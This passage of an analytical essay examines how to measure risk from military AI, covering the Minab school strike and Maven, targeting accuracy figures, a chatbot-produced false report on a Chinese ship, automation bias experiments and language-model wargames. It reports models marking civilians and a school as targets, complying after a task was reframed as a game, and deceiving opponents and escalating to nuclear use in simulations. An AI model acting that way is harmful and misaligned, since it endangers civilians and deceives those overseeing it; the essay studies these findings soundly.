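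Other differences make a military flash crash less likely. Trading programs could exchange the same contracts thousands of times in a few seconds at little cost. Missiles and drones take minutes or hours to arrive, and a weapon has to stop when it runs out of ammunition. Commanders can keep their weapons apart from the enemy's for most of a crisis, whereas trading programs operate in the same market all day. The analogy fits cyber operations better, because programs can act within seconds and copy themselves. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers much faster than he had intended, and within about a day it had slowed or disabled thousands of them.

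Markets also have a much better record of such events. Scharre wrote in 2016 that automatic safeguards halted trading in a handful of shares on an average day because their prices fell rapidly, and that on one day in August 2015 they did so over 1,000 times. Analysts can count these halts and estimate how often they will happen, even though they arise from interactions between programs that nobody has tested together. There is no comparable record of opposing autonomous weapons reacting to each other. War games, including simulated crises between language models, can suggest how those reactions might unfold but not how often they would occur.

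### Circuit breakers

To trigger the five-second pause, the exchange's computers only had to detect that the next orders would move the price too far. The pause worked without a forecast, and the computers did not have to identify the large seller or recognise a feedback loop. The same safeguard later paused trading in Japanese yen futures after someone entered an order by mistake, according to FX Markets' *Fat-finger error halts yen trading on CME*. An engineer can choose a limit beyond which a system should stop, even without being able to list every way it might fail.

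American markets now have several such limits, known as circuit breakers. In share index futures, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent stops it for the day, according to Newsquawk (2025). Overnight, a move of 3.5 per cent within an hour pauses trading for two minutes, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

People react to circuit breakers too. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets after a fall of 5 per cent and closed them for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. Prices reached both limits on two of the first four trading days. Many investors seemed to rush to sell before the rule halted trading, and the regulator suspended it that week. Chinese shares might have fallen sharply anyway, but a limit that works in one market may do harm in another.

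An armed force could build similar limits into its weapons. A drone could return to base after an hour without contact, or a battery could stop after three shots until an officer had checked what it had hit. Such pauses would be more dangerous than in a market, where a needless five-second pause harms almost nobody. A battery that pauses during a real missile attack may let the fourth missile through, and an enemy that learned the limit could send three cheap decoys first. An exchange also stops every trader at once, so nobody loses by obeying. Two rival armed forces would have to agree on a pause in advance, and each would need some way to tell that the other had stopped.

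## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Software that only advises has a pause built in because a person has to approve each attack, but that pause did not prevent this strike.

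### The strike and the records behind it

The most detailed account comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports their account and puts the number of children killed at 123 or more. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Military Times had earlier reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The prosecutor's figure is probably better because it is later and more detailed, but Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* notes that nobody could independently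 verify the Iranian data.

The school building had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and it was still less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall between the school and the base appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

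The main American intelligence database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, since an image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the playground. The images may have been older than reported or too poor to show these details, or someone may have misread them.

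The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and by September officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force the Pentagon to release the report, but it does not appear to have done so by mid-November.

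The main public official findings therefore come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which issued a non-binding report in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding covers Minab and a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. On Minab, the mission concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

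### What Maven does

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which carried out the strike, plans its attacks with the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Maven can also suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend weapons for each attack.

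Several different kinds of AI do this work. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics should name the particular military system they mean, because a criticism of one will not always apply to another. In Maven, image-recognition models label objects in pictures, while Anthropic's language model, Claude, works mainly on text. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises documents, whereas Military Times reports that it also ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

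AI could have contributed to the Minab strike if an image model mislabelled the school, a language model left a warning out of a summary, or the software passed on a wrong database entry that nobody questioned. The public evidence supports only the last of these.

Satellite images and the school's own website show that the site had been a school for years. The evidence about Maven comes from the unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that the site was entered under its old classification and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, this was an unusual kind of automation bias, because the staff trusted the software to make a check it may never have made. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying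 intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Nobody has publicly shown that a model picked out the school, that Claude processed any document about it, or that officers planning the strike without Maven would have rejected the target.

### Old data and thin review

Former military officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame. CENTCOM keeps a list of fixed targets that American analysts have compiled over decades, and military lawyers check it. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to ask. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images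 could have revealed the school.

A similar mistake happened long before Maven. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had been trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and picked the wrong building, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that this was the only strike of the campaign his agency had organised. Pressure to process a long list of targets therefore cannot explain the error.

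Critics focus more on the pace of AI-assisted targeting and how little time it leaves for review. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave this view some support. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had spent hours preparing target lists in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took minutes.

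Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. None of the specialists on these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake, but the specialists' work includes mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target.

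The cuts matter more when the target list is long. If a specialist needs half an hour to check a target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in five days, while one person would need 50.

Both readings are probably right about part of the failure. People left the wrong entry in the database for years, and Maven did not create it. The pace of planning and the missing specialists help explain why nobody caught it in February, but not why nobody had corrected it since 2019, when there was no rush. Maven made it much faster to assemble a list of strikes, but checking what a building was used for still took time. If commanders use the time saved to attack more targets without adding reviewers, each target gets less attention.

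After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Some CENTCOM staff had assumed they already had a similar check, and building it did not require knowing the probability of a stale entry. The new function could lead reviewers to check even less themselves. The Pentagon is also extending Maven to all the armed services, in line with the push for faster adoption in its 2026 AI strategy.

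*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the United States introduced AI to its targeting there, and that there was no evidence AI had reduced it. The increase does not by itself show that AI caused the harm, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the same year the Pentagon founded Project Maven.

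### What the accuracy figures measure

Several accuracy figures for targeting systems are public, but they measure different things. The best known concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. The magazine +972 reported on it in 2024, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the most recent tests, which cover commercial models that anyone can use.

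| System | What the test measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Correct identification of objects | Not stated | About 60% overall, under 30% in bad conditions (human analysts: 84%) |
| Experimental US Air Force model, 2021 | Accuracy in real conditions | Not stated | About 25%, though the model's own confidence was 90% |
| Lavender | Whether people it marked were linked to Hamas | Several hundred people | About 90% |
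| Claude Opus 5.5, tested by Vals AI | Whether it marked the Minab school as a military target | 32 trials on one site | 22 trials (69%) |

The figures for Maven are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated. An accuracy of 60 per cent could mean that the software misses 40 of every 100 tanks but labels nothing else as a tank, which would make it a poor tool but little danger to civilians. It could also mean that 40 of every 100 objects it labels as tanks are something else, which would be far more dangerous. Palantir may have improved the models since then. The figure has little bearing on Minab, because software could identify a building perfectly from above without establishing who was using it.

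The Air Force's result shows the danger of using a model's own confidence as an estimate of risk. An officer who relied on that confidence would have expected one error in ten, but the true rate was about three in four. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed training data that was wrong for the task.

The error rate reported for Lavender comes closest to a quantified risk. According to +972, Israeli staff checked a random sample of people the system had marked during the war and found that about 10 per cent had been marked wrongly. If the sample was 300 people, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent. The magazine reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

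Even if the 10 per cent figure is accurate, it greatly understates the risk to civilians, because it covers only whether the marked person had links to Hamas. The officers told +972 that the army often bombed such people at home, and that early in the war it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. A strike could kill a whole family and the target would still count as correctly identified. The officers also said that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man, so the review would have caught few of the misidentified people.

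Vals AI set out to test whether models would help select targets at all. It used three kinds of task:

- marking targets in drone images, most of them synthetic, from a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine with almost 200 camera views;
- reporting whether people were visible in a drone survey, where a simulated strike followed each positive report and the model then saw the result;
- marking and prioritising military targets in real satellite images of Minab.

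In the drone tasks, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and most continued after seeing casualties. Models that refused usually complied when told they were playing a game.

For the Minab task, the researchers used public photographs from 2024 and 2025, when the wall had been there for years. They counted the school as marked if a model drew a box over it or placed a point inside its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school most often, in 22 of 32 trials, and in 23 of 32 when the researchers presented the task as a video game. OpenAI's models never marked it on ordinary requests, but three of them did in 28, 41 and 34 per cent of trials when the task was presented as a game, Știrile ProTV reports.

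With 32 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude's rate is about 50 to 84 per cent. That interval applies only to more trials of the same kind. All the trials concerned one school, so they can't establish how often the model would mark schools in general. The results for OpenAI's models show that a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at recognising schools. The images showed the same school when the task became a game, so the models' caution must explain at least part of the difference in rates between the two tasks.

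Vals AI acknowledges that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real American military workflows. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic told Bloomberg the tests assess image recognition, not the model's competence in any real operation. These limits are fair, but the tests still weaken Albergotti's argument that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab. Several models made that mistake with images recent enough to show the wall. A model that also searched the internet might have done better.

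### From one target to a campaign

An accurate error rate per target would still not be enough to calculate the risk of a campaign. Suppose that an armed force attacks 1,000 targets and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the expected number is 10, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around that average, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.

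Most such campaigns would have between 7 and 13 errors. Now suppose instead that 100 of the targets come from one old database. There is a 10 per cent chance that the whole database is out of date, which would make all 100 entries wrong, and the other 900 targets are all correct. The average is still 10 errors, but the standard deviation is

100 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 30.

| | Independent errors | One shared database |
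|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 30 |
| Chance of no errors | about 1 in 23,000 | 90% |
| Chance of 100 errors | practically none | 10% |

The shared database is a common cause of failure, like the flooded basement that stops both pumps. A commander who knew only the 1 per cent rate would expect about 10 errors in either case, but no campaign using the shared database would have 10.

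Real errors probably fall between these extremes. If *n* is the number of targets, *p* is the error rate and ρ is the average correlation between the errors on any two targets, the standard deviation is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)).

With a correlation of zero, this gives the 3 calculated above. Over 1,000 targets, a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the spread, to about 10, though an analyst comparing a few targets would hardly notice a correlation that weak.

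A shared cause of error also makes a clean record misleading. Suppose the force checks all 1,000 targets after a campaign and finds no errors. By the testing formula from the missile-defence debate, that would support an error rate below 0.3 per cent. But if the targets share a database, as in the example, the force had a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors. If it relies on a similar database next time, it again has a 10 per cent chance of 100 errors. The 1,000 targets therefore count as only one trial of the database, and ruling out a 10 per cent chance of such a failure would take about 29 clean campaigns.

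Errors also differ in how many people they kill. If the school was the only wrong target among the first 1,000, CENTCOM's error rate that day was 0.1 per cent, which would look excellent in a test. A strike based on an equally wrong entry for an empty warehouse might have killed nobody, and so might the same missiles if they had hit the school at night. To estimate the expected deaths, an analyst would multiply each target's chance of being wrong by the number of people likely to be there, then add up the results. Even if a building beside a naval base is very unlikely to be a wrong target, it can be worth checking again if 150 people might be inside.

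CENTCOM could have estimated how much of its target list was out of date by checking a random sample, though no public account mentions such a check. If 2 per cent of the entries were stale, a sample of 300 would contain about six, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in 400. Checking each entry against a recent satellite image and an internet search might take half an hour, or 150 hours for the whole sample. Analysts could then have seen whether the stale entries came from the same source or period, which would suggest a shared cause. This hazard was easier to measure than the risk of a decoy or an ambush because nobody was hiding the school.

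### A drone that chose its own target

Digital Trends summarises a New York Times investigation of a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators programmed a drone to fly to a petrol station, and an AI system on board reportedly selected the exact object to hit, a choice people would normally have made. The target was most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to reach them and exploded nearby, killing three civilians, including a 19-year-old student.

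Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the drone, and Ukrainian officials said its code showed which kinds of objects the system had been trained to attack. An expert told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting AI killing civilians. Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. Its former defence minister said those tests had not killed civilians.

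The software's role is clearer here than at Minab, but whether the software chose wrongly is less clear. It may have recognised the propane tanks correctly and then failed to steer the drone into them. The operators had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, where civilians would have been in danger even if the drone had hit the tanks. A test of image recognition would therefore have missed much of the risk.

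The two attacks also call for different precautions. At several stages, a person could have compared the Minab target's entry with a recent image. Once the Zaporizhzhia drone began choosing its target, nobody was there to check the choice, so the main safeguards had to come before launch, such as keeping the drone away from places where civilians gather. Russia could estimate the drones' failure rate if it recorded where each one exploded and what it had been aiming at. Outsiders know of one fatal attack but not how many such drones Russia has launched, so they cannot calculate a rate.

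## A false AI-written intelligence report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American armed forces claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot, and it was false. As at Minab, people were acting on wrong data, but this time officials found the mistake while armed personnel were still preparing to board the ship.

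### From a ship's manifest to a boarding party

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026, in an article by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells it most fully in English:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of what it was carrying.
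2. A Special Operations Command analyst put this information into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They learned that a chatbot had helped to produce it and that the chatbot was wrong.

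The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The retellings differ on the second step. In the Indian Express account, the analyst gave the chatbot the secret material, while in Ynet's, the system drew on government databases. The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. If the analyst chose the material, the chatbot may never have had the evidence that would have contradicted its answer. If the chatbot searched the databases itself, the fault may lie in what it retrieved.

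### What rests on unnamed sources

All of this comes from CNN's unnamed sources. Four of them described the move towards an interception, but only two described the boarding team and the aircraft, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. A reader still has only one source if the dozens of outlets that may repeat a story like this all rely on CNN. Some outlets also made the story more dramatic. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* has "nuclear arms" in its headline, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near attack, whereas CNN's sources described preparations to board.

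CNN could not find out which chatbot the analyst used. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's own tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The Pentagon has promoted its GenAI.mil platform for research and formatting documents, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that nobody has established whether the analyst used it.

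CNN could not find out what the cargo was either. The chatbot may have hallucinated, inventing a nuclear component that appeared nowhere in the data, or it may have misread a real item, such as a pump or a metal tube with both civilian and nuclear uses. An invented component would be easy to catch by comparing the report with the manifest, but it would take an expert to catch a misread one.

People have made a very similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. The dispute damaged relations but did not lead to fighting. In November 2025 American special operations forces reportedly boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military-related goods on their way from China to Iran, again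 without a clash. One of CNN's sources said the 2026 report "almost started a war". That is the source's opinion about how Beijing would have responded, and these two cases give some reason to doubt it. However, an armed boarding of a Chinese ship during a war would have been more provocative than either.

NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for investigations by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments. Their letter covers both the ship and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали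 расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) adds that the senators wanted the watchdogs to have access to information about any similar incidents that had not become public. The letter does not open an inquiry, and the senators relied on press reports for both incidents.

The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that no intelligence product sent out contains AI-generated errors. No set of checks can guarantee that, and reports written entirely by people contain errors too. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in China, who warned of the danger of putting speed before verification.

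### Links that somebody could have measured

For the false claim to cause a boarding, the chatbot had to be wrong, the analyst had to miss it, commanders had to act on the report, and the late check had to fail. The expected number of wrongful operations in a year is therefore

The number of wrong AI-assisted reports that commanders act on and the late check misses equals the number of AI-assisted reports multiplied by the share that are wrong, the share of those the analyst misses, the share of those that commanders act on, and the share of those the late check misses.

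In an invented example, an AI system writes 10,000 reports a year, and 1 per cent of them, or 100, are wrong. If analysts miss half of these, commanders act on a tenth of the ones missed, and the late check fails to stop a tenth of the resulting operations, about one wrongful operation would go ahead every two years. Officials would call off about nine others in the same period.

The Pentagon could find some of these figures. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, so the number of requests is on record. It would be more useful to know how many of the answers ended up in intelligence reports, but an armed force can count those only if analysts label AI-generated text.

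**The chatbot's error** is the easiest link to measure. Testers could give it manifests from ships whose cargo they know and count how often it wrongly reports nuclear components. By the testing formula from the missile-defence debate, 3,000 harmless manifests without a false alarm would support a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000. Even that might be far too high, because real cases are rare, as they were for the Patriots over Iraq. If one ship in 100,000 carries such components, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 100 false reports for every true one, so a claim like this needs a second source.

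**The analyst's failure to notice** is harder to measure, because nobody keeps a list of the mistakes that analysts miss. Two reviewers who check the same reports separately can still estimate it. If the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six are the same, then the second reviewer found half of the errors the first had found. If the second reviewer is about as good at finding the rest, the 10 errors are half of the total, so there are about 20:

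total errors = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 16 errors, so both missed about four others. The method, which biologists use to estimate fish populations, assumes that one reviewer's misses are independent of the other's. If both tend to miss the same plausible errors, the real total is higher than the estimate.

**The report's format** may have done the most damage by making the claim seem trustworthy. The Maritime Executive writes that the report was "formatted like any other". Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* describes it as the kind of document that military officials trust. They trust such reports because of the work that normally goes into them, but AI had produced the appearance of one without that work. A simulated attack similarly looked real in 1979 when it appeared on NORAD's live displays. American intelligence standards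 require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain how certain they are. It is unknown whether this report did so or whether it mentioned the chatbot. An armed force could test the effect of the format by giving some officers a false claim in a rough note and others the same claim in a finished report.

The late check worked, but one success is weak evidence that such checks are reliable. Even a check that catches only one false report in twenty could have caught this one. The public also doesn't know why officials looked again. A rule requiring a second look before any boarding will probably work next time, but one officer's hunch may not. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how the military verifies information from AI before acting on it.

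As with the reactor pumps, multiplying the average shares of errors that each person misses would give too low an answer. The reason here is that some mistakes are harder to spot than others. If half the chatbot's errors are obvious and half are plausible, an analyst might miss 10 per cent of the obvious ones and 90 per cent of the plausible ones, or 50 per cent overall. A late checker with the same skills would also miss 50 per cent of a fresh sample. But most of the errors that reach the late checker are plausible, so the two together miss 41 per cent of all errors, rather than the 25 per cent found by multiplying the averages.

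### How people respond to a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on a task like the analyst's. In it, 9,000 adults from nine countries identified aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. The researchers also varied their descriptions of how competent and well tested the adviser was.

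People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also affected the results.

This curve may help explain why, as intelligence officials told CNN, younger analysts who are used to these tools may be more inclined to trust them. They may know enough to rely on a chatbot but too little to doubt it, because using one every day does not teach people how it fails, especially if they rarely find out which answers were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn did not test this, however. Their subjects were members of the public who had a few seconds to look at aircraft, while analysts have training, colleagues and more time.

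With 9,000 people, the margin of error on a simple percentage is about one percentage point, but the rate for special operations analysts reading manifests could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

In a more recent experiment, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave people reasoning puzzles and let them consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. People with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Defense One (2026) reports that people spent less time checking the chatbot's answers, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender", and that they relied on it even when they knew it was wrong. Since the researchers had hidden the errors, the drop in accuracy is better evidence that people did not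 notice them than that people knowingly accepted them.

These figures also show why an organisation might not see the problem. If the same effects held for a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, users' overall accuracy would change by

0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 15 = +23 percentage points.

A manager who measured only average performance would want everybody to use the chatbot. But on the 5 per cent of questions it got wrong, people would do worse than if they had never asked it. Whether using it is worthwhile depends on what those few errors lead to, and with puzzles every wrong answer is equally bad.

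Defense One also covers a Princeton paper, which found that a chatbot's agreeable manner gives people false confidence and keeps them within their preconceptions. Nobody has published the analyst's question about the ship. Asking what was on the manifest is much safer than asking whether the cargo could be part of a nuclear weapons programme, because a chatbot that tends to agree may generate reasons to say yes.

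### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied what language models do when they make the decisions themselves, by having five models play the governments of imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed test on newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

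The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, although models sometimes reduced the violence. When threatened, the models escalated more often than they complied, and they often tried to deceive each other.

If 95 per cent means 20 games out of 21, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 76 to 99.9 per cent. So the high rate is unlikely to be due to chance, even in this small sample, at least for these models in these scenarios. But small changes to the scenarios made a large difference. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. Someone who tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it much safer.

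The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Anthony Corso and colleagues, compared the choices of 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behaviour changed with the choice of model and the instructions. Leaders in a real crisis might also choose differently from people playing a game, where nobody dies if they get it wrong.

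*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. This breadth is useful because a model that seems aggressive in a game about a border crisis might still be cautious about helping a country acquire nuclear weapons.

### From a game to a probability of war

A fixed set of scenarios lets researchers compare models fairly, provided they run enough games. They would need about 140 games with each model to reliably distinguish one that uses nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games from one that does so in 85 per cent. Software can play that many quickly, so this is much easier than repeating a human wargame.

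But nobody can turn Payne's result into a probability of war, because it applies only once a nuclear crisis has begun and a model controls each side. An analyst would also need to know how often such crises occur, whether leaders would consult a model, and how often they would follow its advice. Earlier researchers lacked good data on how leaders respond to false warnings, and there is even less data on how they respond to a chatbot's advice to launch.

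Even a ranking of models from the games may not hold in real crises, because leaders may trust a cautious model more, just as they might trust a warning system with fewer false alarms. If one model advises nuclear use in 95 per cent of crises and leaders follow that advice 1 per cent of the time, nuclear use would result in 0.95 per cent of crises. If another advises it in only 45 per cent but leaders follow that advice 3 per cent of the time, the figure would be 1.35 per cent, even though the second model looked safer in the games.

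The models also change quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 was about nine months old when Payne published his results, and Anthropic had already released a successor. Vals AI later used Claude Opus 5.5 when it tested models on images of Minab. Such rapid change is less of a problem than it would be in a study of people, because researchers can repeat the games with every new model. A military version is harder to test from outside, because its instructions and its access to secret databases could change its behaviour even if the underlying model is commercial.

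The ship incident points to a bigger gap in these simulations. The chatbot supplied a false claim, and people drew a reasonable conclusion from it. As far as anyone has reported, no chatbot advised boarding the ship. A model could be extremely cautious about escalation in Payne's games and still mistake a water pump for a centrifuge part.

Researchers could reproduce the incident more closely by putting a false cargo report into an exercise and counting how many officers ask to see the manifest. They could also compare the usual report format with one that prints the original evidence beside each conclusion drawn by AI. If 60 per cent of 200 officers accepted the false report in the usual format and 40 per cent of another 200 accepted it in the new one, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the armed forces could change the format without waiting for a better model.

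## What military safety standards do without a failure rate

Experiments like these take months, and an armed force often has to judge whether a system is safe enough before it has the results. For American military equipment, engineers make this judgment under the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers everything from explosives to software, but it treats software separately on the grounds that no one can reliably estimate how often software will fail.

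The 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882 still seems to be in force, since a safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May cites it. Its one amendment, in September 2023, mainly added civilian harm to what engineers have to consider. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that a Pentagon group identified 31 non-government standards as possible replacements. Only one was a serious candidate, and the group rejected it, partly because its wording was not contractually binding. By October 2024 the group had listed 62 gaps in the standard, but a successor still needed senior approval (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*).

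### The risk matrix

Engineers list a system's hazards, then rate each one by the severity and likelihood of the harm it could cause. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone or cause a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could permanently injure someone, put three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible hazards cover lesser injuries and losses.

| Probability | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
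|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The higher the rating, the more senior the official who has to accept the risk before the system can expose anyone to it.

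The numerical bands are an example given in an appendix. Engineers should generally use numbers if they have good data, but otherwise they choose between verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur" for a remote hazard. Under the testing formula from the missile-defence debate, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure is remote and about 3 million to show that it is improbable, but an engineer without data can assign either level by choosing its description.

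The rating also depends on what the probability is measured against, which can be one missile firing, one flight hour or the whole life of an item. Suppose a targeting aid causes one wrongful strike in every 10,000 recommendations. Measured per recommendation, the hazard is remote and the risk is serious. Over a campaign with 10,000 recommendations, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 63 per cent if the errors are independent, so the hazard is frequent and the risk is high. Programmes must document their numerical definitions, but an official who sees only the word "serious" would not know which definition the engineers had used.

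### How much control the software has

The standard treats software differently on the grounds that finding a software function's probability of failure "is difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". This fairly describes most new military software before anyone has used it, but it is too sweeping for all software, since an old program that nobody has changed has a record, and testers can sample a new program's outputs.

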